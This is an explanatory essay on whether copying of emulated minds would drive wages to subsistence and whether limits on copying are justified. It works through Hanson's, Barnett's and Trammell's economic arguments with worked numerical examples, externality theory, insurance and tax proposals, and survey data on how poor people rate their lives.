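# Arguments against restricting competition among copyable minds

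## Why copying could push wages down to subsistence

A copyable mind is one that runs as software, so anyone with the file and spare hardware can duplicate it, including its skills and memories. No copyable human mind exists, but economists and philosophers have argued about such minds for more than thirty years because cheap copying would change the market for work. Training a surgeon takes decades, while copying a trained one would take only as long as building another computer. If the supply of able workers can grow that fast, pay may fall until it barely covers the cost of keeping a worker running. Some writers want to prevent this by limiting copying or competition among copies. Their opponents think such limits are unnecessary or would do more harm than the low wages.

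The usual example of a copyable mind is an emulation, a software model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which matches a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal workings at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which may match them by any means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

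Human brain emulation is still far off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map of a nervous system, which covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has about 86 billion. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), scientists estimate that full emulations of a fly or a young zebrafish are three to eight years away and that a human one is a few decades away.

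### The contract lawyer

The wage argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which calls emulations "uploads," works through the case of a single contract lawyer.

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care either way whether the world holds more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, spouse and job, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she might well agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, meaning one it is better to have than not. She would therefore accept if a contract lawyer's wage, plus interest on any savings the copy starts with, covers some minimum standard of living.

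Copying does not require a rich or generous sponsor, because the copy can start in debt. If wages are well above the lawyer's minimum, a lender can advance the price of the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still live acceptably. Hanson then accounts for the lawyer's own feelings about being copied. She may like the company of people who think as she does, and she will dislike the extra competition for work. These feelings raise or lower the wage she requires, but she still agrees to be copied as long as lawyers earn more than that. Her copies share her preferences, so they do the same.

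The other lawyers sell the same service to the same clients, and no client has a reason to pay one of them more than an equally good rival charges. All lawyers' wages therefore fall to about the lowest that any such emulation will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those now working are copies of one woman. Hanson later used the word "clan" for all the copies descended from one original person.

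Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. Running one emulation costs $10,000 a year for hardware, energy and cooling, including loan repayments. An emulated lawyer agrees to be copied as long as the pay is above $20,000, and human lawyers leave the trade once it drops below $50,000. Her copies multiply until 5,000 lawyers, all from her clan, earn $20,000 each. If a second emulation of equal skill will work for $12,000, the number of lawyers rises to about 8,300, and the first clan has to accept $12,000 or stop working. Pay cannot stay below $10,000 for long, because a copy earning less than that cannot pay for the machine it runs on. That floor is the subsistence wage, the pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker running.

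Each new copy cuts the pay of the others, which gives the lawyer a reason to stop earlier. Hanson says in a footnote that his argument needs "a few" willing copiers, meaning enough of them that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. With the invented numbers, a clan that had the trade to itself and decided as a block would stop at about 2,000 copies, with pay just under $50,000. It would then clear $80 million a year above running costs, instead of the $50 million it would clear with 5,000 copies. Two clans might manage to keep to that limit together, but a dozen probably could not, since each gains by adding copies while the others hold back.

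Law is a convenient case because some emulation already has the training. In a trade where none does, Hanson expects copies to learn it whenever the wage exceeds their minimum plus the cost of learning. As with software, the first trained copy is then expensive and duplicates are cheap. Some clans might limit their copies to recover the training cost, and sell their labour for well above the cost of an extra copy. He also allows for other frictions that would slow the fall in wages. Emulations with crude bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors', a clan of people who think alike may do badly at creative work, and workers learn most jobs by watching colleagues, which takes time. In a few trades, these frictions may keep pay above the minimum for quite a while.

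How far pay falls in the end depends on which of two limits it meets. It could meet a limit of values, where no capable emulation thinks another copy worth making at the going wage. Or it could meet a limit of subsistence, where a further cut would make workers so much less productive that they could not afford even the lower standard of living. Hanson grants that with people's present values the first limit would stop the fall early, because few productive people would work for bare subsistence. He expects that limit to give way, since the people who accept the least leave the most copies and lenders seek them out. (The same process gives rise to the fear that competition would weed out traits worth keeping.)

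### How few people it takes

In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as emulations, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. So few people can be enough because each additional person scanned is another chance of finding someone who is both excellent at a job and willing to do it for little pay, and copies of that one person can fill the job everywhere.

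The bound is loose, since with running costs of $10,000 it would allow pay of $40,000, enough for a very different life than $10,000 would buy. It also depends on the book's baseline assumption of competitive markets with little regulation, and there is no emulation economy to check it against. Still, the estimate covers nearly every occupation, and Hanson also expects the wage gaps between occupations to close.

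According to the book, the cost of running an emulation is divided about equally between renting hardware and paying for energy and cooling, and is proportional to the emulation's speed, from at least a million times slower than a human brain to at least a million times faster. The subsistence wage is therefore a price per hour of thought. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed costs a thousand times as much per calendar day as one running at human speed, and does a thousand times as much thinking.

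Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", could also push wages down. A worker splits off a copy in the morning to do one job, and the copy ends or retires by the end of the day. The employer pays only for working hours, not evenings and weekends, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though what the copy learned on the job is lost. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. Competition would then hold the price of labour close to the cost of the working hours alone, and a worker who wanted paid leisure would have to be enough better at the job to make up the difference.

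### Whether the whole economy follows

Copying could push wages down to subsistence only if four conditions hold. Copying must be cheap compared with what a copy can earn. A few capable people must be willing to copy themselves, and there must be too many of them to collude. Some input to production must grow more slowly than the number of minds. And no one can have the power to enforce a ban.

The scarcity condition is the one economists dispute, and the contract lawyer example obscures it. Adding many workers to that one trade lowers its pay because clients want only so many contracts. If every trade grows at once, the new workers also build offices and tools and buy one another's services, so it is no longer obvious that pay has to fall.

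Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch, sets out when it would. The subject there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers in every task, but the arithmetic carries over, since to an employer an extra emulation is an extra worker. Barnett starts from a textbook formula for total output:

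Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and the exponents a and b measure how much output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, adding workers without more capital or better technology lowers the wage.

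If, for example, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a hundredfold rise in the number of workers with capital fixed cuts the wage to about 16% of its old level. If capital also rises a hundredfold, the wage stays the same because of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output.

Land changes the result, because investment cannot make more of it. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital's falls to 0.3, a hundredfold rise in both workers and capital leaves the wage at 63% of its old level, and a millionfold rise leaves it at 25%. Technology would have to become four times as productive to restore the wage after the millionfold rise. This is the Malthusian pattern, after the economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until it has used up the gains from progress. Most farming societies lived this way before the Industrial Revolution.

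Barnett thinks physical capital might be scarce in the first years, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that fast. Faster invention might more than make up for this, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. Over the long run, land and energy would be scarce, because invention has limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages crash below what a human needs to live on before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Wages could fall that low because their floor would become the cost of running machines that do the same work, which may be much less than the price of food. Barnett adds that people could still live well on investments, welfare payments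 or charity.

Two weeks later, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Phil Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that theory alone does not settle whether wages rise or fall when machines can do everything. If machines substitute perfectly for people, wages fall under decreasing returns to scale, as Barnett says, but rise under increasing returns, which could occur because a bigger economy lets workers specialise more. Under constant returns, the result depends on how much capital it takes to build a machine worker compared with the tools that workers use. Wages rise if machine workers are expensive, because most of the new wealth goes into tools, and fall if they are cheap, because the number of workers grows faster than the supply of tools.

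Trammell thinks constant returns fairly describe the economy near present conditions, because natural resources earn only a small share of income. That is a good reason to doubt that pay would collapse in the first wave of copying, but a weaker reason to doubt the long-run forecast. With a land exponent of 0.1, the wage falls only about 7% when the number of workers and their capital double, but it falls by three quarters when both grow a millionfold. Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. If technology improves the uses of capital that need no workers faster than it improves workers' tools, investors move their money to those uses, and wages head toward zero.

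Barnett and Trammell agree closely on the conditions and differ on how likely they are. Even in the optimistic case, though, copies may gain little from high wages. Trammell argues that, under constant returns, human workers lose nothing when a machine can do their day's work on a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable and the power plants earn a lot. An emulation, however, has to buy the electricity and rent the hardware. If plenty of willing copiers compete for both, the rent rises until it takes up most of the wage. A copy with high pay and high running costs is then no better off than one with low pay and low running costs, unless it owns its hardware. The scarcity condition determines what an hour of work will buy and whether biological people can live on it, but it is free copying that pushes a copy's running costs up toward its pay.

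### Ways out

Hanson has also made the broader claim that in the long run, living standards will probably settle near subsistence for humanity's descendants of any kind. In reply, around 2010, Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* listed six ways this might not happen. Hanson answered several of them in the comments, but said his forecast was mostly about median income. Dai thought the average mattered too, since a single owner of half the world's income could do a lot with it without affecting the median.

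In one of Dai's scenarios, physics or the nature of value may turn out to put no limit on economic growth. Hanson conceded that he could not prove otherwise but said that present physics is still the best guide to the limits. Another scenario relies on "selfish memes", ideas that spread by getting people to devote their resources to the idea instead of to having children. Hanson objected that having children may be a good way to spread an idea. Dai also explicitly assumed a world without uploads here, and the scenario looks weaker in a world with them, since a devotee could serve the cause best by making more devotees. Uploads also weaken one commenter's hope that populations level off by themselves as countries grow rich. Hanson had argued in 1994 that evolution works too slowly on ordinary humans to undo low birth rates soon. But copies need no upbringing or schooling, so those willing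 to copy themselves would outnumber those who were not within a few rounds of copying.

Dai also lists recurring disasters, such as wars and epidemics, that keep numbers down. If factories can replace lost minds, disasters would have to destroy minds faster than the factories make them. Nations with too many people and too few machines might also lose power to better-equipped rivals, and so learn to limit their populations. Hanson thought the economics behind this idea was weak. In the discussion, Dai connected it to a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that specialised AIs without feelings might do most of the work most efficiently. In that world there may be few poor minds, because few minds of any kind would be working.

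People could bring about the two remaining scenarios on purpose. In the first, which Dai labels "Singleton", a world government or a superpower imposes population control everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word more broadly, for any single decision-maker at the top. In the second, defensive weapons become so strong that a nation, or even a family, can limit its own numbers and keep everyone else out. Hanson accepted that such enclaves might stay rich, but pointed out that this would not keep the world's median income high, because most minds would live outside them.

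### Restriction, and the replies to it

Restriction means curbing copying or competition among copyable minds. The simplest form is a copy limit, an enforced rule that keeps the number of copies below what the market would produce. A tax on emulations and their copies is milder, and Hanson prefers it to a ban, with the proceeds going to people made worse off by the change. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than under free copying, but still faster than in a world without emulations. He also noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

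The case for restriction starts with the harm that low wages would do. A copy on subsistence pay has little left for leisure or emergencies, and if its money runs out it may lose its hardware, which for an emulation is both body and brain. Biological people who live by their work would lose their income too, unless they owned enough shares or land to live on. Individual restraint does little to prevent this, because a lawyer who refuses to copy herself loses her place to one who agrees, and wages fall just as far. Supporters of restriction therefore want a rule that binds everyone.

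Opponents of limits on copying give four replies. Some accept that wages would fall to subsistence but deny that this would be so terrible, because a mind can be poor and still have a good life. Others argue that a vast population of modest lives may be better, taken as a whole, than a small population of rich ones. A third reply is that copying and competition make the economy grow, so a limit would deprive everyone of a share of that growth. Fourth, Hanson writes that strong global coordination could hold copying down, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Opponents add that any power able to find and stop every illicit copy on Earth might be a worse danger than low pay.

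A more basic question than all four is whether the copying harms anyone. The lawyer agreed to be copied. The copy remembers agreeing and, by her own standard, is glad to exist. The lender makes a profit, and the client pays less for a contract. The only people with an obvious grievance are the other lawyers, and their grievance is that someone offered the same work at a lower price.

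## Whether an extra copy harms anyone else

The undercut lawyers' lost income is what economists call a pecuniary externality, an effect on bystanders that reaches them only through prices. Their clients' savings offset the loss. A real externality, such as factory smoke, affects people without passing through any market, so there may be no gain to offset the harm. Opponents of copy limits say that cheap copying does pecuniary harm, and that a government has no more reason to stop it than to stop a second bakery from opening.

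Economists made this argument about ordinary births long before anyone applied it to copies. The National Academies' *Can a couple's fertility behavior impose costs on society at large*, a report chapter from the 1980s, gives the example of a farmer who plants an extra acre of wheat. This lowers the price only slightly, but it does so for the whole crop, so the other farmers together lose a noticeable sum, which consumers gain. Restricting planting to prevent that loss moves income from consumers to farmers, whereas curbing pollution can, in principle, leave everyone better off.

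### Who gains and who loses

Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and workers, the formula from the previous section with both exponents set to one half. Capital is fixed at 100 units. With 100 workers, output is 100 and the wage is 0.5. Then 300 copies join the workforce.

| | 100 workers | 400 workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| Wage | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
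| Pay of the first 100 workers | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| Pay of the 300 new copies | 0 | 75 | +75 |
| Income of capital owners | 50 | 100 | +50 |

The owners could pay the first workers 25 to cover their loss and still be 25 ahead. Half of the owners' gain of 50 is what the first workers lost, and the other half is new, because the copies add 100 to output and are paid only 75.

A single extra copy adds 0.499 to output and earns 0.498. The other hundred workers together lose 0.248 and the owners gain 0.249, so everyone else combined gains 0.001. Because the copy's pay nearly equals what she adds, there is no net loss to others for a tax or a limit to correct.

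The copies earn 75 before expenses. If each copy costs 0.25 to run, they spend all of it on hardware and energy, but everyone else is still 25 better off. The reply therefore does not depend on whether the new copies' lives count as a gain, which is a question for population ethics.

Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proved that when families choose how many children to have, the outcome is efficient if they trade at common market prices, affect one another only through those prices, and make good decisions within the family. The result still holds when land is scarce and crowded, because crowding affects other families through prices.

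Golosov and colleagues first had to redefine efficiency. By the usual definition, an outcome is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. That test requires the same people in both outcomes, so it cannot compare one person who consumes two units of a good with two people who consume one each. They offer one definition that compares only people who are born and another that gives the unborn preferences too, and they prove a version of the theorem for each. *Efficiency and Future Generations*, which deals with greenhouse gases, also finds that common notions of efficiency fail when future people are included. It offers a new one that preserves the usual economic lessons but makes them matter less in practice.

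A clan may meet the condition about good internal decisions more easily than a family. Golosov and colleagues show that the condition holds if parents and children are perfectly altruistic towards each other, or if parents can settle their children's conduct by contract. An original and her copy start with the same memories and preferences, and the original can agree to the terms before the copy is made. But an efficient outcome may still be very unequal, and the theorem does not rank efficient outcomes.

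### Who owns the capital

If the first 100 workers own the capital in equal shares, the 300 copies raise each original worker's income from 1 to 1.25. An original worker with half the average holding breaks even, and one with no capital loses half her income. If ten of the hundred own all the capital, their incomes rise from 5.5 to 10.25 each, while the other ninety workers' incomes fall from 0.5 to 0.25 each.

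Hanson's 1994 claim that nearly everyone could gain assumes something like the equal case. If most biological people held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if enough of the copies' wages went to repay those loans, most people could stop working and still get richer. He suggests letting people swap a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, but he expects some of them not to bother and then to demand that politicians fix the mistake. He adds that political systems have often missed deals that would have left everyone better off, and could miss this one.

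The reply shows that the winners could pay the losers, but supporters of restriction can fairly answer that the winners probably won't. Hanson himself writes elsewhere that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, which makes the example of the ninety workers more realistic than that of the hundred equal owners.

The National Academies chapter gives a further reason to care about a pure transfer. Extra births move income from landless workers to owners, at least in the short run, and so increase both poverty and inequality. If people mind living in a society with more of either, the chapter counts this as a true externality and a case for restricting births, which it compares to the case for redistributing land. The comparison suggests that redistribution could replace the restriction. In the example, a payment of 25 from the owners ends the poverty without stopping anyone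 from being copied.

### Staying rich while outnumbered

The economist Bryan Caplan (2009), in *Good News About Subsistence*, argues that parents who fear their neighbours' many children will push wages down can protect their own family. They can have fewer children and put the money they save into a trust that holds capital, land or anything else that gains value as the population rises. Their descendants will be a shrinking share of the population, but they will not die out as long as the family replaces itself.

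In the example, a person who owns one unit of capital and also works has an income of 1 when there are 100 workers. If copying became cheap enough to raise the number of workers to 10,000, her wage would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, but the return on her capital would rise from 0.5 to 5. Her total income would be about five times as high, while workers without capital would lose 90% of theirs.

Caplan was writing about biological people and explicitly excluded simulated lives, but Hanson has said much the same about emulations. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick 2004) quotes his prediction that someone who limited her own copying might "turn an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth".

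Another of Caplan's points applies less well to emulations. He says "subsistence" in a crowded future would mean that children had become so expensive that the average person could afford only two. Entertainment, art and science would be cheap, he argues, so anyone willing to forgo a child could have plenty of fun instead. A human wage at that level includes the cost of raising two children, and a person can spend that money on something else. An emulation's subsistence wage covers only her own hardware and energy, so she has nothing comparable to give up.

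Readers of the original Econlib post raised other doubts. A commenter called Granite26 predicted that after a few generations the majority would call the heirs' share unfair and insist on dividing it. Another, Tim Tyler, objected that the plan needs a population that grows exponentially, whereas the space available to settlers grows at most with the cube of time. Once the total population can no longer grow, fast copiers can increase their numbers only by displacing others. They would displace tenants before landowners, though, so the heirs are safe as long as others respect their title, and Granite26 predicted that this respect would not last.

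### Insurance and taxes

A worker with no savings cannot follow Caplan's advice, but she may be able to afford insurance. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson proposes a way to insure people against losing their jobs to machines. The scheme depends on a measurable event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by a set date. A fund buys shares, bonds and property from around the world and splits each holding into two claims, one that delivers the assets if the event happens and one that delivers them if it does not. Exactly one claim will pay, so the pair is always worth as much as the assets, and the fund takes no risk by splitting them.

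Workers buy the claims that pay if the jobs disappear. Investors who think this unlikely buy the claims that pay if the jobs remain, and if they are right they earn a better return than ordinary shareholders. If $100 of assets is split into claims priced at $5 and $95, a worker pays $5 for a claim on assets that may well be worth more than $100 if the jobs disappear. The prices also provide a public forecast, here a roughly 5% chance that the jobs disappear.

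Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk at about $300 a year. That seems too low, because at those odds $300 buys about $30,000 of cover, which replaces one year's pay for a job that is gone for good. To replace the income indefinitely at a 5% return, a worker would need $600,000 of cover, costing $6,000 a year, or a fifth of her wage. The true cost is probably between the two, because capital should earn much more after machines take over the work. If Barnett's guess of a 1 in 3 chance of a wage crash before 2045 is right, the yearly risk is nearer 2% and the cost roughly doubles.

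The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an insured person would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less society will suffer. He added that current regulations may prevent anyone from selling such insurance to workers, and that changing those rules may be most of the work needed.

Revenue from a tax on copies could also compensate the people made worse off by them. The National Academies chapter favors taxes and subsidies over fixed limits on births, because a tax deters the people who want a child least, whereas a limit also stops people who want one very much. Enforcing a limit would also almost certainly require coercion.

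Suppose that, in the example, a government wants to stop at 225 workers and each copy costs 0.25 to run. The wage is then 0.333, and the first 100 workers have lost 16.7. Under a copy limit, the 125 copies that get a place keep the difference between their wage and their running costs. A tax of 0.083 per copy produces the same number of workers and raises 10.4 that the government can pay to the first workers. Either way, the combined gain after running costs is 18.75, compared with 25 under free copying. With capital fixed, it would be better to allow free copying and tax the capital owners, provided they cannot avoid the tax.

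### When every clan copies at once

Supporters of restriction can answer that workers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. Suppose the first 100 workers are four clans of 25 emulations who own no capital and cost 0.25 each to run. If nobody copies, each clan has a surplus of 6.25 after running costs. If only one clan triples its numbers, its surplus rises to 11.9 and that of each other clan falls to 4. If all four triple, each has a surplus of 2.9, but a clan that held back while the others tripled would have only 1.7. Each clan therefore does better by copying, whatever the others do, but when all of them copy they lose more than half of their surplus.

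The dilemma is real, but sellers in any competitive market face the same one. Bakers would all earn more if they agreed to bake less bread, but their customers would pay higher prices. When the four clans triple, they lose 13.4 together and the owners of capital gain 36.6. An agreement among the clans would protect them but cost the owners more than it saved the clans. That may be worth it if the owners are rich and will not share, but the agreement is then a way to redistribute money, and opponents of restriction can ask why the government should not do that directly.

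One problem with free copying is that copies may vote. Suppose the first 100 workers own the capital equally, so that free copying has raised their incomes from 1 to 1.25. The 300 copies now have three quarters of the votes. If they vote to divide all output evenly, everyone gets 0.5, which is half the first workers' original income. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification in a world of copies, and that large clans would at least have obvious candidates to represent them.

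The economist David Friedman (2006), in *Externality Exercise*, recalls arguing against people who thought that each additional child made everyone else poorer. He says a child is not born owning an equal share of the world's resources. Where people own those resources, the child gets some only if the child or the parents offer something of at least equal value in return. Friedman grants that the argument fails for things nobody owns, such as clean air. Voting is another case where an extra copy imposes a real externality.

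An extra copy can harm others if it arrives with a vote and an equal claim on public money. Even a compensation scheme can have this problem. If the government takes 25 from the owners and pays it out per head, the original workers get about 0.06 each instead of the 0.25 they each lost, and every clan can collect more by copying itself. Paying a fixed list of people would solve the compensation problem, and giving votes to clans instead of copies might solve the voting problem, though a clan of a million copies would surely object.

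For other real externalities, the standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm. *Calculation of a Population Externality* (Bohn and Stuart, 2015) starts from the known result that if people cause externalities, each birth does too, and efficiency calls for a tax or a subsidy on having children. A subsidy can be appropriate because some spillovers are good, such as ideas that others can use. Friedman warns that people who want to ban something tend to add up the harms and overlook the benefits, and that people who want a subsidy do the reverse.

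### Races that destroy the prize

Competition can also do real harm by using up the value of what the competitors are competing for. Suppose a star is worth 100 to whoever settles it, nobody owns it, and ten colonies have equal chances of getting there first. Each will spend up to 10 on the race, so together they may spend the star's whole value. If somebody owned the star and auctioned it, the winner would also pay close to 100, but that money would go to the seller, whereas the fuel burned in the race is lost to everyone.

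*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this race on the largest scale. Colonists spread among "oases", such as stars, that lie far apart in space. A colony lands, grows and then launches "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to reach an unoccupied oasis gets it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonies are free to follow their own values, which vary enough, over a long enough time, for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

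The key quantity is the number of new colonies each colony founds. If a colony can launch N seeds and must launch A of them for one to survive the trip, it founds N/A new colonies. For example, a colony that can build 1,000 seeds and makes short hops, on which 1 in 100 survives, founds ten colonies. A rival making longer hops, on which only 1 in 1,000 survives, would found just one, but it would pull ahead because it would spend less time stopping at stars.

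N/A is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive. As long as it is above 1, somebody can give up surviving seeds for more speed, so at the frontier it falls to exactly 1. Each colony there uses everything its star can provide for fast growth to replace itself with one colony farther out. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

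This is the strongest example of competition that harms everyone, but it depends on long chains of generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement of the universe from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts it with a model in which settlers cross very long distances in one trip. That model has few generations, so selection has less time to favour the fastest settlers, and the settlers use limited resources. Hanson makes only a modest claim for his assumptions in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a plainer account of the same idea. He gives at least a 5% chance that they will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now.

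In the later account, the area behind the frontier can also partly recover. If even a few colonists stay behind, they can resettle it with whatever resources the racers left, and they can hold it because attacking a developed oasis would take more resources than it would yield.

In Hanson's 1998 model, the waste comes from the lack of ownership, and the number of colonists matters only because each can take unowned resources. On Earth, courts and land registries already prevent most races to claim resources, so the model gives little support to a general limit on copying. At the frontier, a copy limit would be as hard to enforce as a property right. Hanson argues that a strong central government could in principle hold colonists to a slower pace, but only if it acts early. Once enough colonists with varied aims are moving away fast enough, no threat or reward sent after them can reach them.

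## What life at a subsistence wage would be like

If those who gain from copying do not compensate those who lose, most copies would own little and live on wages close to the cost of running them. Many people think this prospect is grim enough on its own to justify a limit. Hanson answers that they are picturing the wrong kind of poverty, because poor people today go short of food, warmth and medicine, and an emulation needs none of these.

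### Comfort without money

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that emulations on near-subsistence pay need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death. A software body gets hungry only if somebody programs it to. Accidents would also matter less. Hanson estimates that an emulation could afford to save a copy of itself at least once every five minutes, as it experiences time, so if its hardware burned, it would lose only a few minutes of memory.

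Pleasant virtual surroundings, like the minds themselves, would be cheap to copy. Once an artist has designed a virtual house with a sea view, adding another tenant costs almost nothing. Hanson therefore expects emulations to spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual places, where nobody can physically hurt anyone, and to work in virtual offices that are pleasant without being distracting. Their hardware would sit in dense, hot cities whose cooling pipes might carry out water close to boiling, but emulations would seldom have a reason to look at it. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib in June 2016, Hanson adds that poverty would hurt less where nearly everyone is poor, and that automation would leave most workers with at least modestly challenging jobs.

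He also expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans of copies, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, mindful and less prone than most to anxiety and bad moods, and most would have lived 50 or more subjective years. Such people might bear a working life that would crush somebody picked at random. They would usually have a right to suicide too, so a copy who found life unbearable could end it, though a wish to go on living may not prove that a life is good.

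Biological people might not have these comforts. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a possible future in which most humans scrape by on small savings and generally cannot afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that are widely available. The online reading group *Superintelligence 18* thought this unlikely, because people who keep some capital should do well.

Members of the same group doubted that luxury would benefit the emulations much. One thought the benefits must reach a limit, because escaping hunger and cold is a fixed gain and a nice view can give only so much pleasure. Another thought that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose their jobs to others who thought only about work. Hanson replied that an office can be luxurious without being distracting. That answers the second worry for the people first chosen for copying, but it is a weaker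 answer for their copies after many rounds of competition.

### What would stay scarce

Suppose running a mind costs 1 unit per subjective hour, whether it is working, resting or asleep. A full day then costs 24 units. If work pays 2 units an hour, the mind has to work 12 hours a day to pay for itself.

| Pay per hour of work | Hours of work in 24 | Hours left | Hours left after 8 hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
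| 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 10 |

A mind must work for a share of its life equal to its hourly running cost divided by its hourly pay. Hanson guesses that emulations would work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, which implies pay of 2 units an hour if the running cost is 1 unit an hour. He also estimates that wages would fall to within about a factor of four of running costs, which allows for anything from a six-hour day to no free time at all. For a mind that needs eight hours of sleep, the true subsistence wage in this example is 1.5 units an hour, because at that rate it must work whenever it is awake.

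Virtual luxury would not make free time cheaper. A virtual palace costs almost the same as a bare cell, and an hour in either costs the full price of running a mind for an hour. Company can be expensive for the same reason. Hanson expects that most emulations could not afford intelligent characters in virtual worlds, since somebody has to run the mind behind each one. Friends who pay for their own time are more affordable, and he expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would then socialise mostly with one another.

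The calculation leaves out several things an emulation could do that a human worker cannot, such as pausing and paying only for storage. But a paused mind experiences nothing, so pausing changes how much it experiences in a calendar year, not the share of its life spent working. At 2 units an hour, each hour of work still pays for one hour of anything else.

Running more slowly has a similar effect, since it lowers an emulation's cost per calendar day but not per subjective hour. This matters most when income falls. A human worker whose pay halves may go hungry, but an emulation could run at half speed and keep the same balance of work and rest, if it can find someone who will accept slower work.

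Running slowly also makes retirement cheap. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries and to retire when younger ones outcompete them. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed costs about 9 units a calendar year. If savings return 5% a year, 175 units will keep the retiree running indefinitely, and a worker earning 2 units an hour can save that by giving up 88 hours of free time over a career. But the retiree would need a thousand calendar years to live through one subjective year, and Hanson notes that the life expectancy of slow retirees would depend on how long the civilisation around them stayed stable.

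Many short-lived copies would exist for about one subjective hour and spend nearly all of it working. They would remember the original's evenings and holidays but have none of their own. Hanson thinks emulations would see a copy's end as choosing not to remember part of themselves, rather than as a death. If competition from these copies pushed the price of an hour's work below 1.5 units and towards 1, an ordinary long-lived worker could not afford even eight hours' sleep.

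### How poor people rate their lives

Nobody can ask an emulation whether this life is worth having, so the nearest evidence comes from poor people. Hanson relied on them in *Poor Folks Do Smile*, a post on Overcoming Bias. In the comments, he said he was talking about real poor people, who suffer compared with the rich but "on average overall have good lives". One reader replied angrily that thousands of people starve to death every day and hundreds of millions are malnourished, so poverty does mean suffering for very large numbers of people.

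Life at a subsistence wage could be good on average even if many of the lives were terrible. Testing whether the average is good requires knowing how poor people rate their lives and at what rating a life stops being worth living.

*Measuring people's preferences*, a 2019 report by the research organisation IDinsight, covered 1,800 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya. On average, they rated their lives 2.8 on a ladder from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best. People who consumed twice as much rated theirs about 0.4 steps higher, and people with a health condition about 0.3 steps lower.

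The second number is much harder to find. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collected every survey estimate they knew of for the neutral level, the point at which life is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

| What the researchers asked about | People asked | Answer, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The step at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
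| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against its quality | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| Being alive rather than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
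| The least acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average neutral level is 2.82, almost exactly where the poor Ghanaians and Kenyans placed themselves. A person might live another 30 years at 2.8. If the neutral level is 0.56, those years are worth 2.24 × 30, or about 67 points. They are worth 24 points if it is 2, slightly less than zero if it is 2.82, and minus 75 if it is 5.3. Whether the same life counts as clearly good or clearly bad therefore depends on which question the researcher picked.

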